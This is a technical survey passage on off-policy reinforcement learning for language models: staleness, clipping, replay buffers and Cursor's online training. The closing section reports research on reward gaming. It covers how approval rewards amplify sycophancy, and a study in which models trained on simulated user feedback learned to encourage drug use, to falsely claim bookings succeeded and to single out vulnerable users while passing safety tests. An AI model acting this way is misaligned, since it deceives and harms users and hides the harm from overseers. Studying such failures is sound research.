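The ratio can also apply to a whole response. Suppose the token is one of 100 and the other 99 have ratios of 1. With token-level ratios, only that token gets a weight of 5, whereas a sequence-level ratio, the product of the token ratios, gives all 100 tokens a weight of 5. Since such products become extreme in long answers, *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiad problems, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. In this example the mean is 5^(1/100), or about 1.016, so a limit near 1.2 would not affect the response. The geometric mean allows comparisons between short and long answers, but it is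 not the true importance weight.

Token-level ratios have a different weakness. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) found it in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 1,024 updates on each set of responses. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio, clipping removed more and more tokens and accuracy levelled off early. With limits of 0 and 5, accuracy rose quickly but then collapsed. The collapse was caused by below-average responses containing a token that the current model would almost never write, with a ratio of, say, 0.0001. Later tokens in the response could still have ratios near 1, so training kept adjusting them at full strength, although the current model would almost never reach that point in the text. Removing only the improbable tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens after them did. Their method, μ-GRPO, therefore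 ignores any below-average response that contains a token with a ratio below a tiny threshold.

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) keeps more old samples by clipping the change from a recent version of the model instead of the change from the version that wrote the response. Suppose the recent version gave the token in the example a probability of 45%. The current model's 50% is 1.11 times as high, which is within the limits. The method multiplies this ratio by 45%/10%, or 4.5, to correct for the age of the sample, so a good token keeps its full weight of 5.

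Ritter and colleagues do without ratio weights and clipping. For each response, their method, OAPL, minimises

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_j)/\beta}$$

where G is the number of responses to the prompt. If two of eight responses are correct and β is 0.5, the loss is lowest when each correct response is 2.8 times as probable as it was under μ. For a correct response whose ratio has already reached 5, the update lowers its probability. This pull towards a definite target may help explain how OAPL could train with a lag of more than 400 updates. Ritter and colleagues report that it matched DeepCoder, a publicly available coding model, with about a third as many generated responses.

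### How much lag recent systems tolerate

In AReaL, some processors write responses continuously while others train. When new parameters arrive, the system interrupts unfinished responses and continues them with the updated model, so one answer may come from several versions. It also delays new requests that would exceed a chosen limit on staleness. Fu and colleagues tested several limits on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, measuring staleness in training steps that each contain several updates. These are the scores on AIME 2024:

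| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | PPO clipped against a recent version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Ordinary PPO scored lower with an age limit of 4 than with a limit of 8, probably by chance, since each score comes from a single run. With the corrected method, a limit of 8 lowered the score by about 1 point, and removing the limit lowered it by about 5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, AReaL cut training time from 57.7 hours to 25.4 and scored 63.1, compared with 63.0 for the synchronous version.

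Tian and colleagues trained on much older data. Over 4,096 updates, μ-GRPO generated new responses four times, compared with 1,024 times for standard GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and total training time in hours.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per refresh | GRPO, 1,024 updates | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6% (22.7 h) | 18.3% (19.3 h) | 22.9% (18.6 h) |
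| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% (23.7 h) | 41.8% (17.9 h) | 48.0% (18.1 h) |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% (20.5 h) | 25.5% (13.3 h) | 29.7% (12.4 h) |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% (58.2 h) | 41.2% (23.6 h) | 48.2% (25.9 h) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% (61.9 h) | 60.2% (54.5 h) | 68.6% (51.3 h) |

Tian and colleagues also tried generating all the responses at the start for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This scored 45.7%, compared with 48.0% for four refreshes and 47.3% for eight. The loss from offline training was much smaller than Lanchantin and colleagues found with DPO. But Tian and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, chosen on the test benchmarks, which inflates all the scores and would also hide a collapse late in training.

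Other studies disagree about how harmful lag is. *GAC* (2026) reports that its method reached 53.7% on Qwen3-8B at a lag of 16, against 53.8% for on-policy training, while other corrections fell 4 to 5 points short. But one of those corrections, M2PO, came within 0.2 points of standard GRPO when Tian and colleagues tested it on the base version of the same model with 1,024 updates per refresh. The two teams used different training settings, and each had reasons to tune its own method more carefully than its competitors'. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) found that accuracy fell for every algorithm it tested as the number of updates per batch of responses rose from 4 to 16. *COPC* (2026) reports that its method still outperformed other asynchronous methods at a lag of 64, and trained 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO. The method also corrects the advantage estimate, which otherwise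 still depends on how the older model would have continued the response.

The learning rate, which sets how far the model moves in each update, may partly explain the disagreement. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the learning rate and the refresh interval on two small Llama models, without any special correction for staleness. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, training was stable with an interval of 8 updates but collapsed with 16. At half that rate, it was stable with 16 but collapsed with 32. Doubling the interval therefore required roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

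Unstable runs often improved before they failed. At the lower learning rate, with an interval of 32, the collapse came after 320 updates, so a trial of 200 updates would have missed it. Most of these results come from one run per setting, and the exact limit doesn't carry over to other methods. Lanchantin and colleagues trained successfully on mathematics with DPO at an interval of 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The product of their interval and learning rate is about 60 times the largest that was stable in the main GRPO experiment.

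Old responses can also be less accurate because they answer harder problems. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of fresh responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one version old, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Longer responses are more likely to finish after a model update, and the median length was 1,495 tokens for the older responses and 1,015 for the fresh ones. A rule that throws away old responses may therefore remove many long answers to hard problems. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while the model writes a response from the lag that builds up while the finished response waits for training. Developers can shorten the wait without penalising long answers.

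### Differences between generating and training software

Training that is meant to be fully on-policy is usually slightly off-policy, because large systems generate responses with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software. The two programs do arithmetic in different orders and round differently, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters.

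*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the full ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{new}}}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}}{\pi^{\text{gen}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Suppose the generating software gives a token a probability of 0.100, the training software gives it 0.110 with the same parameters, and an update raises this to 0.120. The update changes the probability by a factor of 1.09, and the difference in software changes it by a factor of 1.10. PPO-style clipping usually applies only to the update's factor, so it doesn't limit the error from the software.

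*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several remedies. Developers can truncate or mask the second factor, use the more precise FP16 number format in both programs, or make both perform identical calculations. For models that send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, the training software can repeat the subnetwork choices made during generation. *Beyond Precision* found that truncating or masking sometimes only postponed a collapse, and recommends adjusting the learning rate during training.

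The same problem affects logs. A developer who recomputes an old response's propensity with training software will get a slightly wrong value, and the errors can add up over a long response. It is safer for the service to store each token's probability when it generates the response.

### On-policy training with live users at Cursor

Cursor Tab, the code-completion model in the Cursor editor, trains on reactions to its latest version and shows a suggestion only when it is confident enough. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

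$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. With rewards of 1 − c for an accepted suggestion and −c for a rejected one, the threshold would be c, so Cursor can choose how selective the model should be. Without a penalty for rejected suggestions, the reward would not discourage the model from showing every suggestion. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

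Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect reactions for the next training step, which allows 12 to 16 versions a day. Jackson and colleagues justify releasing this often by pointing out that the policy-gradient formula requires samples from the policy being updated.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1%, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if users had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The main benefit was therefore fewer interruptions, which is what the reward encourages. The figures come from the company, and Jackson and colleagues report neither a controlled comparison nor how much of the accepted code programmers kept.

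### Choosing how often to refresh

The compute needed for generation matters most when a program or reward model can score responses immediately. If answers are long and vary in length, training on responses from a model a few updates old saves a lot of time, as it did in AReaL. Fu and colleagues note that the advantage can be smaller with short answers. When generation takes a great deal of compute, generating new data in a few large batches may be enough, but the developer needs to test the learning rate over the full planned run.

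If the reward comes from users, the interval between batches can't be shorter than the time users take to react. At Cursor's pace, 100 fully on-policy steps take about eight days. If the reward were whether users return within a week, 100 steps would take almost two years, or ten weeks with ten updates per batch. A signal this slow is more useful for training a reward model, which can then score new responses immediately.

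Collecting fresh user data also exposes people to models that nobody has fully tested. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in a two-hour cycle. If a bad update spoils one extra request in 100, it affects about 330,000 requests before the next version arrives. Showing new versions to 1% of users would reduce this to about 3,300 and still collect reactions to some 330,000 requests. A poor code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, so Cursor can accept frequent releases more easily than a service that recommends medicines. The medical service would be safer if it generated and scored new responses privately and released a model only after testing. Its developers would still need to update the reward model periodically with new user reactions, because the policy's responses gradually move away from those that users have judged.

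## Building and using a replay buffer

A developer who refreshes the data less often trains for longer on each batch of responses, but still discards the whole batch when the next one arrives. A replay buffer keeps old responses so that later batches can combine them with new ones.

The idea is much older than language models. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, trace it to Lin, who in 1992 stored a system's past experiences and presented them again to a Q-learning network. DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari games, trained on random draws from a buffer that deleted its oldest entries first. Prioritised experience replay, published a year later, made some draws more likely than others. It chose stored step i with probability

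$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}}$$

where the priority p_i is usually the size of the network's error in predicting the value of that step. At α = 0 every step is equally likely, and at α = 1 a step with twice the error comes up twice as often.

Q-learning is well suited to reusing old steps because its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), doesn't depend on which policy chose the recorded action. The network's error on an old step can also be recalculated each time that step is drawn. Policy-gradient training, by contrast, needs responses from the current model. A GRPO advantage also depends on the other responses the model wrote at the time, so updating it requires generating a new group. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most training of language models uses rollouts for a few updates and then discards them. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs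 with Experience Replay* (2026) attributes this habit to a widespread belief that good results require fresh data, and argues that strictly on-policy training isn't the best choice when generation takes a lot of compute.

"Replay" can also mean mixing earlier training text into fine-tuning so that the model doesn't forget what it knew. Developers of open models rarely publish their training data, so *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) substitutes similar web text and trains on it by ordinary next-token prediction. With ρ such examples for each new one, training takes ρ + 1 times as much computation, or twice as much when ρ = 1. Replaying rollouts, by contrast, is meant to reduce the computation spent on generating data.

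### When replay saves time

Suppose a training step spends 80 seconds generating responses and 20 seconds updating the model. If half of each batch comes from the buffer, the model writes only half as many new responses, and the step takes 40 + 20 = 60 seconds. Replay then saves time only if training needs fewer than 100/60, or about 1.67, times as many updates to reach the same accuracy. With generation time g, update time u and a share s of the batch from the buffer, the limit is

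$$\frac{g+u}{(1-s)\,g+u}$$

The figures in this example are realistic. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that generation takes around 80% of training time. If generation and updating took 50 seconds each, the limit would fall to 1.33. It also falls when generation time doesn't shrink in proportion to the number of responses, which is common because a batch isn't finished until its longest response is. If halving the number of responses only cuts generation from 80 seconds to 60, the limit is 1.25.

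Many methods add stored responses to a full set of new ones. Generation still takes 80 seconds, and with half as many stored responses as new ones, the update takes 30. Each step then takes 110 seconds instead of 100, so replay saves time only if it reaches the same accuracy with at least 9% fewer updates.

### What one stored answer does in GRPO

A hard problem adds nothing to a GRPO update if all eight of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose the buffer holds one correct answer from an earlier step. Adding it makes a group of nine with a mean reward of 0.111 and a standard deviation of 0.314, which gives

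$$A_{\text{stored}} = \frac{1-0.111}{0.314} \approx 2.83 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.111}{0.314} \approx -0.35$$

The update now makes the stored answer more probable and each of the eight wrong ones slightly less probable. RLEP gives the same numbers when all 16 fresh answers are wrong, because its two stored answers are also one ninth of the group.

The developer added the stored answer because it was correct, so the mean of 0.111 no longer estimates how often the model succeeds. This distortion grows with the number of stored answers. If four of eight fresh answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Adding eight correct stored answers to the group changes these advantages to +0.58 and −1.73.

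*RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by computing advantages separately for fresh and stored answers. With eight of each, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 43.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks. When all 16 answers shared one group, it averaged 27.2%, well below the 39.5% it scored without replay. RLEP's shared groups did well, perhaps because only 2 of the 18 answers were stored ones.

Separate groups also have a drawback, because the stored answers then help only if they include both successes and failures. A single stored answer has no others to be compared with, and eight stored answers that are all correct each have an advantage of zero.

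### What to keep and when to delete it

A buffer can store whole groups or single rollouts. Storing a whole group keeps all the rollouts that were compared to compute its advantages, but if only one of eight answers was correct, it also keeps seven failures like the many in new batches. Yoo and colleagues therefore store single rollouts, each with its advantage, its token probabilities and the training step at which the model wrote it. Each entry takes only half a megabyte, and their largest buffer fitted into 6 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

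The main weakness of storing single rollouts is that their advantages go out of date. A correct answer in a group with seven wrong ones has an advantage of 2.65. If the model soon solves that problem half the time, a fresh correct answer gets 1.0, but the stored one keeps its 2.65, so training still gives it a large weight even though the model has already improved on that problem.

Yoo and colleagues add to the buffer only rollouts from groups with mixed results. These made up about half of all rollouts for a model with 4 billion parameters and a third for one with 0.6 billion. Zhang and colleagues, whose RLEP buffer held only correct answers, also tried replaying failures. They found no measurable improvement and suggest that models make too many different kinds of mistakes for old ones to be useful.

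A buffer of successful answers can reduce the variety of the training data. If it holds only one answer to a hard problem and training returns to that problem ten times, the model sees the same text ten times and may memorise it without getting better at similar problems. The stored answer may also have reached the right result through faulty reasoning, which replay would reinforce.

The simplest way to decide what to delete is to limit the number of entries, but the same limit lets entries get older in some runs than in others. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 entries would cover about 10 steps of training for the 4-billion-parameter model and 14 for the smallest model. They set a maximum age of 10 steps instead. *Le Critique* (2026) uses each rollout at most twice, but it uses the buffer only to train a network that predicts rewards. *ExGRPO* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026) removes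 problems from the buffer once the model has solved them, so that replay concentrates on harder ones.

### Which entries to draw

Yoo and colleagues use the size of each answer's advantage as its priority. In a group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones, the correct answer's advantage is seven times the size of each wrong answer's. At α = 1, the correct answer would account for half of all draws from that group. They chose α = 0.5, which lowers its share to 27%, compared with 12.5% if every answer were equally likely to be drawn.

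Priorities can go out of date as well. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain this using the effective sample size. The variance of the importance weights is the χ² divergence between the new policy π and the old policy μ, which is at least $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)} - 1$. For n stored samples, this gives

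$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(w)} \le n\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\mu)}$$

At most 37% of the buffer is still effective when the KL divergence is 1, and less than 1% when it is 5. Ma and colleagues assume that the divergence grows steadily during training, so they multiply each priority by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where Δ is the rollout's age in steps. With τ = 500, a rollout with a priority of 3 falls below a fresh one with a priority of 1 after about 550 steps, whereas without the age factor it would always rank higher.

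They tested this on search, mathematics and puzzle tasks, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Ordinary prioritised replay did worse than no replay on all seven main tasks. These are four of them:

| Task | No replay | Ordinary priorities | Priorities that fade with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a search engine | 50.8% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| AIME competition mathematics | 20.5% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
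| Box-pushing puzzle, scored from −1 to 3 | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
| Geometry questions with diagrams | 47.5% | 44.7% | 48.1% |

The comparison gives replay an advantage, because the replay runs made two extra updates for every round of new rollouts. The scores are also the peak of each run, so they don't show how well a checkpoint chosen in advance would perform. On the box-pushing puzzle, τ = 1,500 failed as completely as ordinary priorities. Replay brought little or no benefit on two other tasks, an easy navigation puzzle and school mathematics that the model could already do.

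### How much of each batch should be new

Stored rollouts can make the gradient less noisy because they add samples, but they also bias it towards what was right for an older model. Tian, Su and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple model. Let v_F and v_R be the variances of the gradients from fresh and stored data, Δ the largest bias in the stored one, and a its weight. If the errors of the two gradients are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is at most

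$$(1-a)^2\, v_F + a^2\,(v_R+\Delta^2), \qquad \text{lowest at } a = \frac{v_F}{v_F+v_R+\Delta^2}$$

If both variances are 1 and there is no bias, the stored data should get half the weight, which halves the error. If the bias is 3, the best weight is 9%, and a weight of one half would raise the error from 1 to 2.75. A small amount of replay always helps in this model, but only because the model keeps the number of fresh responses fixed. Replacing fresh responses with stored ones would increase v_F.

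Developers rarely know how large the bias is, so ReFlow limits it indirectly by capping the age of stored data and its share of each batch, and by giving it less weight. If stored responses make up at most half of a batch and each counts half as much as a new one, they carry at most a third of the total weight in the gradient.

Yoo and colleagues build each batch from every new rollout that has a non-zero advantage, plus half as many stored ones. Game-playing systems usually draw the batch from a single pool of old and new data. If that pool holds ten steps' worth of old rollouts and one of new ones, only about 9% of a uniform draw is new. For the 4-billion-parameter model, drawing from one pool lowered average accuracy to 23.5%, compared with 26.7% without replay, even though the draws used the same advantage-based priorities.

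They also changed one setting at a time for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of problems solved in at least one of 8 or 16 attempts.

| Setup | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 15.8% | 27.6% |
| Full method | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Maximum age of 1 step | 16.5% | 29.6% |
| Maximum age of 30 steps | 16.0% | 27.3% |
| Maximum age of 60 steps | 15.3% | 26.7% |
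| Single rollouts, all equally likely | 16.2% | 29.0% |
| Whole groups, all equally likely | 15.9% | 27.5% |
| Fully proportional priority (α = 1) | 16.0% | 27.4% |
| As many stored rollouts as new ones | 16.0% | 28.0% |
| Old and new rollouts in one pool | 16.0% | 27.1% |

Each row comes from a single run, and the full method's run was lucky. Over three runs, the full method averages 30.3% in the last column, not the 32.4% shown, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Most of the single changes therefore can't be ranked reliably. The clearest pattern is that accuracy fell steadily as the maximum age rose from 10 steps to 60, by which point replay did worse than no replay.

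*ExGRPO* found that drawing half of each batch from the buffer worked best. The best share probably depends on the age of the stored data and how the method selects it, so a developer can't simply copy it from one system to another.

### Scores and time saved

Yoo and colleagues ran their main comparison three times for each of the three smaller models. Every run lasted 200 steps, and the scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

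| Qwen3 base model | GRPO without replay | Simple replay from one pool | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 11.2% | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| 4 billion | 27.8% | 26.9% | 29.4% |
| 8 billion (one run, smaller batches) | 29.8% | – | 30.0% |

The largest gain, 1.7 points at 4 billion parameters, is also the least certain. It is only about 1.2 standard errors because the runs varied so much, while the smaller gains at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters are each more than three standard errors. The 8-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing. Yoo and colleagues suggest that it could already solve more of the training problems, which left fewer rare successes to replay, but a single run isn't enough to establish that.

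Replay lengthened each training step of the 4-billion-parameter model from 194 seconds to 241, so it could save time only by matching GRPO's 200-step result in fewer than 161 steps. It took 151 steps to reach the level at which GRPO's average accuracy settled, which saved about 6% of the time. For problems solved at least once, it took 138 steps, a saving of 14%. When Yoo and colleagues compared the two methods after training on the same number of tokens, replay was ahead by 0.75 points in average accuracy and by 2.5 points in problems solved at least once, despite training on 14% fewer prompts.

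RePO reports larger improvements from much shorter training. Li and colleagues trained five Qwen models on 1,024 problems for three passes and used replay only in the last pass. Average scores on the seven benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 18.4 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, training took about 15% longer, and the share of steps that produced any gradient rose from 31% to 46%.

RePO's gain of 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is doubtful. It is the difference between RePO's 35.8% and a GRPO score of 17.4%, but the same model scores 28.2% without replay in the paper's separate comparison of selection rules. Measured against that run, the gain is 7.6 points.

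| Stored answers that RePO selects | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 38.4% |
| Random | 30.6% | 35.4% |
| All | 23.8% | 41.5% |
| Most recent | 35.8% | 42.3% |
| Highest reward | 28.4% | 43.6% |
| Most varied rewards | 29.4% | 36.5% |

Choosing the most recent answers was the only rule that clearly helped both models. Some of the other rules lowered accuracy for one model or the other, so a buffer with a poor selection rule can be worse than no buffer. Li and colleagues used the most recent answers for two of the five models and the highest rewards for the other three, so each model in the table got the rule that worked best for it. If they chose the rules after seeing these benchmark scores, the main results are too favourable.

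RLEP's improvement in final accuracy was smaller than its saving in steps. Replay raised the best score on AIME 2024 from 38.2% to 39.9%, or about half a problem out of 30. The best score rose from 19.8% to 22.3% on AIME 2025, and from 77.0% to 82.2% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. The buffer contained answers from a fully trained model, so part of the gain may come from imitating a better model, a benefit that a buffer filled during the same run couldn't provide.

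Zhan and colleagues report that ExGRPO raised the scores of five models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, by an average of 3.5 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.6 points on general ones. They also found that it stabilised training where on-policy methods failed.

ReFlow has the largest reported speed gain, processing training data up to 2.06 times as fast as other systems with similar or better accuracy. But it also moves processors between generation and training as demand changes, so replay accounts for only part of the gain. When Tian, Su and colleagues simply reused a fixed fraction of the previous step's responses to train Qwen3-4B, the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

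*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* is more encouraging, if taken at face value. It reports that a well-designed buffer greatly reduces the computation spent on generation without lowering final performance. The other results suggest that most of the difficulty is in designing the buffer well.

### Buffers of user reactions

In all of these experiments, a program or a simulated environment supplied the reward. User reactions can't be recomputed, and Yoo and colleagues make no claim about training on human feedback.

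When users supply the rewards, replay mainly reduces the time spent waiting for feedback. If each update needs 10,000 reactions and users provide 5,000 an hour, taking half of the 10,000 from the buffer cuts the wait from two hours to one. The update itself takes little time in comparison, so replay shortens training overall if it requires fewer than about twice as many updates as training without it.

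Prioritised draws are much riskier with clicks than with mathematics. Suppose a service shows the same reply 1,000 times and 2% of users click, as the baseline predicts. The 20 clicks each have an advantage of 0.98 and the 980 other displays each have an advantage of −0.02, so they cancel out and the reply's probability stays the same. If the buffer draws entries in proportion to the size of their advantages, half of the draws are clicks. The average advantage of a draw is then +0.48, and training makes the reply more probable even though the reply did no better than expected.

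Drawing a correct mathematics answer more often at least reinforces a correct answer, because its text differs from that of the wrong ones. Here, the text is identical and only the users' reactions differ. Weighting each draw by 1/(N P(i)), where N is the number of entries in the buffer, removes the error. Prioritised replay traditionally includes this correction. Yoo and colleagues deliberately omit it so that rare successes count for more, but a team that trains on clicks should keep it.

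Mixing logged and predicted reactions in one GRPO group can let a single user's reaction decide whether training strongly encourages or strongly discourages a reply. Suppose a developer adds a stored reply that a user clicked on, with a reward of 1, to a group with seven new replies whose predicted click rates are all 4%. The stored reply gets an advantage of 2.65. If that user hadn't clicked, its reward would be 0 and its advantage −2.65. Scoring all eight replies with the same reward model avoids this problem.

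Stored reactions also go out of date when users' preferences change. Importance weights can't correct for that, so the buffer needs an age limit in days as well as in training steps.

Keeping two separate stores is probably safest. One holds user reactions for training the reward model, with each reaction counted once per pass. The other holds responses for training the policy, and the developer rescores them whenever the reward model changes. Rescoring makes user data more like mathematics data, because the rewards of old responses no longer stay fixed. But the new scores are still predictions, and a buffer that favours high scores will repeatedly draw the responses that the reward model overrates.

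## How models game engagement rewards

When a reward model overrates a response, as Meta's did with repetitive ads, more user reactions can correct the error. But proxy gaming can also happen when the reward model predicts users' reactions perfectly, because people sometimes approve of responses that don't help them, and collecting more of the same reactions can't correct that.

### Why approval favours agreement

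Suppose a user believes something false. The model can correct the mistake (a candid reply) or go along with it (an agreeing reply). Users approve of 40% of candid replies and 55% of agreeing ones, and before training the model is candid 90% of the time. If the reward is the approval rate, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. At β = 0.05, this gives

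$$P(\text{candid}) = \frac{0.9\,e^{0.40/0.05}}{0.9\,e^{0.40/0.05} + 0.1\,e^{0.55/0.05}} \approx 0.31$$

| β | Candid replies | Approval when the user is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 41.5% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 42.9% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 45.0% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 50.4% |
| 0.02 | 0.5% | 54.9% |

The drop in candour barely changes the service's overall approval rate. If users are mistaken in 5% of conversations and approve of 70% of responses in the rest, overall approval rises from 68.6% to 69.0% as candour falls from 90% to 31%, so a developer who looks only at approval would think the model had improved slightly.

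Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general condition. (Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong.) Let p be the starting share of agreeing replies, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(r/β) over agreeing and candid replies. Training then changes the share of agreeing replies by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

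(Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) If the model almost never agrees with false beliefs, the factor p(1 − p) is small and training has little to amplify. With the same approval rates and β = 0.05, a model that starts out candid 99.9% of the time is still candid 98% of the time after training.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares checkpoints from each training stage of three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. It finds that sycophancy arises mainly while models learn to predict text and imitate worked examples, before any training on preferences. The theory may be partly compatible with this finding, because those earlier stages set p and a biased reward can then multiply it. But the finding is evidence against blaming preference training for all the sycophancy in a finished model.

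The condition compares averages of e^(r/β), which depend heavily on the highest rewards. Suppose every candid reply gets a reward of 0.5, while 90% of agreeing replies get 0.4 and the other 10%, which are especially flattering, get 0.9. Agreeing replies then average 0.45. With a strong KL penalty (β = 1), training slightly lowers the share of replies that agree, from 10% to 9.7%. With a weak penalty (β = 0.05), it raises that share to 97%. A reward could therefore appear to discourage sycophancy in a short or strongly penalized trial run, when a longer run or one with a weaker penalty would produce a great deal of it.

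Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of replies that endorse a false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from increasing is β log(m₁/m₀). In the approval example, this is 0.15, exactly the gap between the two approval rates. In the example with rare flattering replies, it is 0.28 at β = 0.05, even though agreeing replies have the lower average reward. The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove the original 10%. It also requires a way to tell when the user is mistaken, since penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

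### Simulated users and a vulnerable 2%

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how unsafe an initially safe model can become when trained for user approval. They ran several rounds of KTO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, Llama talked to simulated users, and another language model, playing the user, rated Llama's messages from 1 to 10. For training, they labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as liked and the lowest-rated sixteenth as disliked.

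| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user goes ahead |
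| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users vulnerable. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful habits in the vulnerable users and gave the rest appropriate advice. In a similar run with 10% vulnerable users, the model told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days that a small dose would get him through the working week. When the researchers changed only his character traits, it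 praised him for staying clean and suggested other ways to cope.

A model can learn to give harmful replies to vulnerable users even when they are a small minority. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve of 90% of harmful replies and 40% of good ones, while everyone else approves of 5% and 70%. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, a harmful reply earns 6.7% approval on average and a good one 69.4%, so training favours good replies. If the prompt reveals who is vulnerable, training favours harmful replies for those users and good replies for everyone else. The same would happen if half of users were vulnerable. With 2% vulnerable, overall approval rises by only one percentage point.

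A model can learn to tell vulnerable users from others even when the notes don't mention gullibility. In tests where half of the users were vulnerable, the researchers replaced the character traits in the notes with a favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, and the model learned the difference even faster. In another test, they gave both groups identical opening messages, so that only the users' later replies could distinguish them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

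As one remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data, but this did little to reduce the harm. It did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety examples, the harmful training had barely changed those scores, and it had not changed them at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

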